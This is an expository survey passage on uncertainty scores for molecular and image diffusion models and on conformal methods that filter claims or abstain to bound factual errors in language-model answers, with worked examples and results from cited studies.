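An atom in a generated molecule is stable if it has a permissible number of bonds, and the molecule is stable if all its atoms are. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models*, Seij, Naesseth, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty could predict atom stability, molecule stability and chemical validity.

The method generates each molecule once. During the last tenth of generation, it varies the weights of the network's final layers at selected steps and measures how much the predicted noise changes. The uncertainty score is this change averaged over steps, atoms and features.

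The researchers generated 10,000 molecules with each of two models trained on QM9, a collection of small organic molecules. The table gives Spearman rank correlations between quality and two scores, uncertainty and negative log-likelihood. A good score has a strong negative correlation with quality.

| Measure of quality | EDM: uncertainty | EDM: likelihood | GeoLDM: uncertainty | GeoLDM: likelihood |
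|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule is stable | −0.284 | −0.150 | −0.333 | −0.171 |
| Atoms are stable | −0.305 | −0.160 | −0.334 | −0.178 |
| Molecule is valid | −0.212 | −0.100 | −0.266 | −0.147 |

Uncertainty correlated with molecular stability nearly twice as strongly as likelihood did, but the correlations were weak for both. Uncertainty accounts for about 8% and 11% of the variation in stability (the squares of its correlations, −0.284 and −0.333), and likelihood for 2% and 3%.

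These percentages slightly understate how useful the score is, because stability is a yes-or-no property and even a perfect score could not reach −1. If a share $p$ of the molecules is stable, the correlation $\rho$ and the AUROC $A$ for finding unstable ones are related by

$$|\rho| = \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If 80% of molecules are stable, the strongest possible correlation is about −0.69. A correlation of −0.284 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70, and likelihood's correlation of −0.150 corresponds to 0.61. An AUROC of 0.70 is useful for deciding which molecules to discard first, but it is far too low to certify that any one molecule is stable.

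Generating 20,000 EDM molecules and keeping the 10,000 least uncertain raised molecular stability by about 10% and lowered the share of distinct molecules by about 1%. Switching to the better GeoLDM model raises stability by about the same amount. If stability rose from 80% to 90%, the filter would have discarded 3,000 of the 4,000 unstable molecules, along with 7,000 stable ones. Losing that many stable molecules is acceptable when generating molecules takes little compute and the next step is a long simulation or an expensive laboratory test.

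The method failed on GEOM-Drugs, a collection of larger, drug-like molecules, which are the kind chemists would most want to filter. Filtering by uncertainty or by likelihood was no better than choosing at random, and Seij and colleagues did not establish why.

Another test casts doubt on whether the score measures uncertainty due to limited data. Seij and colleagues replaced the Laplace approximation with random noise of equal size on every weight, which ignores how precisely the data determine each one. The score's correlation with molecular stability barely changed, from −0.284 to −0.269. They conclude that the score mostly measures the network's sensitivity to small changes and only loosely reflects uncertainty due to limited data. The score for images uses the same approximation, so it may have the same limitation.

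### Samples that fall between the training data

OOD detection on outputs, which the realism score already does in a simple form, suits one kind of error particularly well. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, define a hallucination as a sample $x$ that has almost no probability under the true distribution $q$:

$$q(x) < \epsilon.$$

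In one experiment, researchers trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster. Some of the 100 million samples it generated fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. A sample of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster. Such samples became rarer when the model had more training data or took more steps, or when the clusters were further apart.

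The cause lies in the score function, the slope of the log density, which determines the direction the model moves a sample. Between the clusters at 1 and 2, this slope jumps from about −192 at 1.48 to +192 at 1.52, which pushes samples strongly towards one cluster or the other. A neural network learns a smoother version of this jump, so its push is too weak near the middle and some samples remain there.

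Models trained on more complicated data made similar errors. Each picture in one dataset contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but the model sometimes drew two of the same shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. Aithal and colleagues suggest that these faulty images are also blends of nearby training examples, although this is harder to verify for hands than for numbers.

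One method detects hallucinations by measuring how much a sample fluctuates during the last few steps of generation, which resembles comparing successive drafts from a diffusion language model. On artificial data, it removed over 95% of hallucinations and kept 96% of valid samples. At those rates, if a batch of 10,000 samples contained 100 hallucinations, the filter would remove about 95 of them and discard 396 valid samples. Most of the discarded samples would be valid, but only about five hallucinations would remain.

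Other uncertainty scores can miss these samples. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine clusters of points in two dimensions. BayesDiff and the last-layer method assigned low uncertainty to points between the clusters, while FLARE assigned them high uncertainty.

The definition works best when researchers know the true distribution, as they do for artificial shapes. With real data they have only examples, so a detector may also reject valid samples that resemble none of them, which in drug discovery may be the molecules chemists want.

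### Realistic images that are false

An output can also belong to the right distribution and still be wrong. An early example was in medical image translation, which turns one type of scan into another to spare the patient a second scan. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) explained in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* how methods such as CycleGAN can add or remove signs of disease. These methods predate today's diffusion models, but the problem comes from their training goal, which is to make translated scans match the distribution of real scans of the target type.

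Suppose half the original scans show tumours, but all the target scans used in training come from healthy people. A discriminator learns that a tumour marks a scan as translated, so the translation model can fool it by erasing tumours. The result looks like an ordinary scan of a healthy brain. If the target scans contain more tumours than the originals, the model has the opposite incentive and may add them. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of such methods in cancer imaging, describes the same incentive.

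In this case, OOD detection on the output would accept the false scan, because a scan without a tumour matches the target data. It might reject a faithful translation that kept the tumour, which would look unlike that data. An uncertainty score would not help either if slightly different versions of the model all erased the tumour.

Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated images directly. The review suggests checking whether translation preserves important features. If experts have marked the tumours, developers can also add a training loss that penalises changes in those areas.

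## Conformal guarantees on generated text

An uncertainty score can rank answers or images from most to least doubtful, but a developer cannot tell from the ranking alone where to set the threshold or how many errors will pass it. Conformal prediction uses labelled held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. It works with any score and any model, including one whose internals are hidden. The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but the system then discards more correct text.

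### Where the guarantee comes from

The method assumes that the calibration examples (the labelled ones) and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. For $n$ calibration examples, a new example $Z_{n+1}$ and any reordering $\pi$,

$$P(Z_1, \ldots, Z_{n+1}) = P(Z_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\pi(n+1)}).$$

Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Last year's questions and today's do not if users have started asking about different subjects.

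Suppose that every example has a numerical score and that no two scores are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores. With 99 calibration scores there are 100 possible ranks, so the new score has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. In general, for an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, where

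$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. An error target of 5% requires at least 19 calibration examples. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite.

For a classifier, conformal prediction usually produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For generated text, a set of all plausible answers would be too large to use. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead treat a single answer as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from any statement that he was born in a particular Kentucky town. A vaguer answer corresponds to a larger set, which is more likely to include the truth. Their method therefore deletes claims from an answer until the rest is all correct with the chosen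 probability.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

The method has a calibration stage, which needs labels, and a filtering stage, which does not.

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, meant to be higher for true claims.
3. People label the claims, and the developer records the highest score of any false claim in each answer. An answer with no false claims gets minus infinity.
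4. The developer sorts these records and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold.
5. For each new answer, the system keeps only the claims that score above the threshold, and a language model joins them into a text.

Suppose a calibration answer makes four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the claim that scores 0.7 is false. A threshold of 0.7 removes the false claim, but it also removes the two true claims below it. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, the developer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded scores. If that is 0.8, the developer removes every claim that scores 0.8 or less from new answers. The chance that a new answer still contains a false claim is then at most 10%.

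Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that, without ties, the probability of a wholly correct answer exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. In this example, that probability is between 90% and 91%. The guarantee applies to whole answers, so about nine in ten filtered answers should contain no false claims.

Their most successful scoring function generated five more answers to the same question and subtracted the number that contradicted the claim from the number that supported it. Semantic entropy could also serve as a claim score.

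### Correctness gained and text lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 inputs each from FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (Google queries) and MATH (mathematics problems). They labelled the claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. The figures below are approximate.

| Task | Answers wholly correct before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
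|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Google queries | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add $i^5$, $i^{-25}$ and $i^{45}$. It wrongly gave the middle term as $i$ and concluded that the sum was $3i$. The filter removed the wrong step and the conclusion but kept the two correct terms, leaving the user one term to work out. The filter removed every claim from a biography of a high jumper, so the final text only recommended a search engine.

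To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on a random half of each dataset and tested on the other half, 1,000 times. On average, the share of correct answers closely matched the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer usually has only one. Even with 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the true rate would vary between sets with a standard deviation of about three points.

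### A guarantee for each kind of question

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In the example of the thousand requests, a filter could meet a 90% target while being right on 95% of the 900 familiar requests and only 45% of the 100 unfamiliar ones.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) studied biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They grouped the people by page views. The standard conformal method's reliability varied between groups and was substantially lower for people who probably appeared less in the model's training data.

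Their alternative lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt and response, such as the topic. They fit the threshold $g(X)$ by minimising the pinball loss, a penalty on the difference $r = S - g(X)$ between an answer's calibration score $S$ and its threshold:

$$\ell_\alpha(r) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,r & \text{if } r \geq 0,\\ -\alpha\,r & \text{if } r < 0.\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, setting the threshold too low costs nine times as much as setting it too high by the same amount. The best constant threshold therefore lies above about 90% of the scores. If the features record which group a question belongs to, the same is true within each group. The full procedure also allows for the new answer's unknown score, which gives the guarantee

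$$P(\text{filtered answer is acceptable} \mid X \in G) = 1-\alpha$$

for every group $G$ that the developer has chosen in advance. A guarantee for each individual question is impossible without stronger assumptions, unless the system is willing to return almost nothing.

For the biographies, this method was similarly reliable at every level of popularity. It kept more claims about frequently viewed people than about obscure ones. However, a biography counted as acceptable with up to three false claims, because the available scores were too weak to give useful results if none were allowed.

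Cherian and colleagues also let the promised probability vary from question to question. At a fixed level of 90%, their method removed nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer to a question about the shingles vaccine, but at 63% it kept almost all of it. The method chooses the level, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports it to the user. On medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were correct. The longer answers are more informative than empty ones, but at a level of 63%, more than a third of them could contain a false claim.

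A better score can preserve more text without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues trained a combination of four claim scores to keep as many claims as possible. At the 90% level, it kept 39% of claims on the medical questions, compared with 24% for the score that counts supporting answers.

### Abstaining on whole answers

A short answer may contain only one claim, so the model either gives it or abstains by answering "I don't know". Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, calibrate this choice. In one version, the model gives a main answer, samples ten more, and counts how many it rates as similar to the main one. It abstains if the count is below a threshold $\lambda$.

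Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of the $n$ calibration questions that the system answers wrongly at that threshold. An abstention does not count as an error. The chosen threshold is the lowest that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target error rate, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the system getting the new question wrong.

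The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system declines 60 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 40 wrong, it meets a 10% target, although a quarter of the answers that users receive are wrong.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Gemini Pro on questions about people's daily schedules, some of which led to long answers. Their results omit the correction in the formula, but it hardly matters with 3,200 calibration questions, so the comparison of the scores is fair. At a 10% target, the model abstained on 11% of questions and erred on 7% when the score counted similar answers. It abstained on 23% and erred on 8% when the score was the probability of the answer. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

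Like semantic entropy, this score misses consistent errors, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge, but those errors still count toward the error rate measured during calibration. If a model's samples all give the same wrong answer on 12% of questions, a system that relies on the number of similar answers can meet a 10% error target only by abstaining on every question.

### Checking for shift

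The guarantee no longer holds if new questions are not exchangeable with the calibration questions. If the share of unfamiliar requests in the example above rose from a tenth to a half, the filter's overall rate would fall from 90% to 70%, even with the same model and threshold.

An OOD detector can check the method's assumption if it compares new questions with the calibration set rather than the model's training data. Questions about rare diseases may be scarce in the training data, but the average guarantee still holds if the calibration set contains them in the same proportion as they appear among new questions. Popular trivia questions are out of distribution for a system calibrated only on medical questions, even if they were common in the training data.

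The argument about ranks also provides a test for distribution shift. A developer computes an OOD score, fitted on other data, for 99 calibration questions and one new question. If all 100 are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new question has a 1% chance of scoring highest. An alarm that sounds only when the new question scores highest therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so frequent alarms are evidence of shift.

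An alarm means the promised error rate may no longer apply, but it does not show that an answer is wrong. The new questions may even be easier. For example, an English-to-French model translated legal texts better than familiar sentences. If there is no alarm and the premise holds, up to one in ten filtered answers may still contain a false claim, and the test does not help to find them.

Changes to the model can also break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the temperature and the degree of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely. These settings changed the distribution of conformal scores even when the tasks stayed the same, so tests that used the same settings as calibration substantially overstated reliability in deployment. A detector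 that examined only the questions would miss this change. Comparing claim scores before and after the change might reveal it, but checking whether high-scoring claims are still as likely to be true requires new labels.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mismatched calibration data in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers with the help of reference documents. When they filtered answers from the open model Qwen3-4B using a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. With some scores, the filter still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and results with the same scores differed for other models.

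In another test, the team replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and correctness fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target rate, but many more answers were then empty. Recalibration adjusts only the threshold, so it can't make the score better at separating false claims from true ones.

### Reweighting for a known shift

If a developer knows how the mix of questions has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee without new labels. Each calibration question $x$ receives a weight

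$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the calibration data. The threshold is then the lowest value $\tau$ for which the answers with calibration scores $V_i$ up to $\tau$ have enough of the total weight:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,V_i \leq \tau} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x_{n+1})} \geq 1-\alpha.$$

When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule. Li and colleagues argue that an OOD detector should estimate the same ratio, but with foreign inputs in place of the questions asked in use.

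If 10 of 100 calibration questions are medical but half the questions in use are, each medical question gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56. The ten medical answers then count as much as the other 90 combined, so the threshold depends heavily on a few labels. A common formula puts the effective sample size at only about 36 equally weighted answers.

Reweighting works only if the calibration set contains every kind of question that occurs in use. If it has no medical questions, no weights can make up for their absence. The chance that an answer to a given question is correct must also stay the same between calibration and use, so reweighting for the mix of questions cannot restore the guarantee after the developer changes the model.

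Cherian and colleagues' method gives a similar protection without an estimate of the new proportions. If filtered answers are acceptable 90% of the time in each group, they are also acceptable 90% of the time in any mixture of those groups. More generally, the guarantee covers every shift within a class of shifts that the developer specifies beforehand. It does not cover a new group or a change within a group, such as medical questions shifting toward rarer diseases.

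### Labels from people and from models

The guarantee depends on people to label which claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto argue that the method needs few labels, since 50 answers per task were enough for their experiments and each claim needs only one label. But the labels are specific to one model and one kind of question, so a developer who changes either may have to collect new ones.

Later studies often use language models as labellers instead. In Cherian and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the medical answers and also judged whether reference answers supported its claims. With such labels, the guarantee is only that the judge would accept the filtered answer. If the judge overlooks a false claim in 5% of filtered answers, a nominal 90% guarantee could mean that only 85% of filtered answers are correct. Chen and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human ones, which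 helps to estimate this gap but does not remove it.

### Empty answers

Under this method, an answer with no claims counts as correct because it contains no false ones. A system could therefore meet a 90% target by returning empty answers to nine out of ten questions and a false answer to the tenth.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on questions that could require several rounds of document searches. At a target of 95%, filtering raised the share of fully supported responses from between 55.6% and 76.0% to between 95.8% and 97.2%. But only 9.7% to 51.4% of responses still contained any claims after filtering.

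A later study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), let the model decide whether to search again. The table gives results in percent at the same 95% target.

| Model | Questions | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5 | 23.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2 | 10.7 | 89.1 |
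| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2 | 43.2 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38.7 | 27.1 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21.0 | 11.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.2 | 39.1 | 94.6 |

For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, about 98% of all filtered answers counted as fully supported, but only 89.1% of the answers a user could read did. That is still much better than the 65.3% without filtering.

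The small calibration sets probably made the losses worse. Each dataset had 60 questions, with 30 used for calibration. With a 95% target, the rule selects the largest of the 30 calibration scores, so one false claim with a very high score can cause the rule to remove every claim from most new answers. The score is also a weak guide to truth because it measures how closely a claim resembles a retrieved passage and how closely the passage resembles the search query. A sentence with one wrong date could therefore score nearly as well as the correct version. The labels are also less certain because the same model family wrote and verified the claims in each experiment.

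Researchers have tried to make the requirement less strict. Mohri and Hashimoto allowed a fixed share of the remaining claims to be false, but this kept little extra text. Cherian and colleagues' adaptive levels keep more, but with a weaker guarantee. Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers are non-empty and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to recognise entailment scored claims as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Developers can therefore try better scores with little computation, though all the scores Chen and colleagues tested kept few true claims at high targets.

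### True claims that mislead

Deleting a claim can also make the remaining text misleading. Suppose an answer says that a drug is safe for most adults and that pregnant women must not take it. If the filter deletes the warning for its low score, the remaining claim is true but dangerous to a pregnant reader. The method never counts this as an error, because it defines an answer as correct if it follows from the reference, and removing a claim never makes an answer harder to derive.

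In a milder case from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. Its answer listed four people with that name and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only a blues musician and did not indicate that the name was ambiguous.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses a related problem in chains of reasoning, where a true step may make no sense if the filter has deleted an earlier one. Its method keeps claims that are coherent together as well as factual. This only partly answers the objection about omissions, because the claim about the drug is coherent without the warning.
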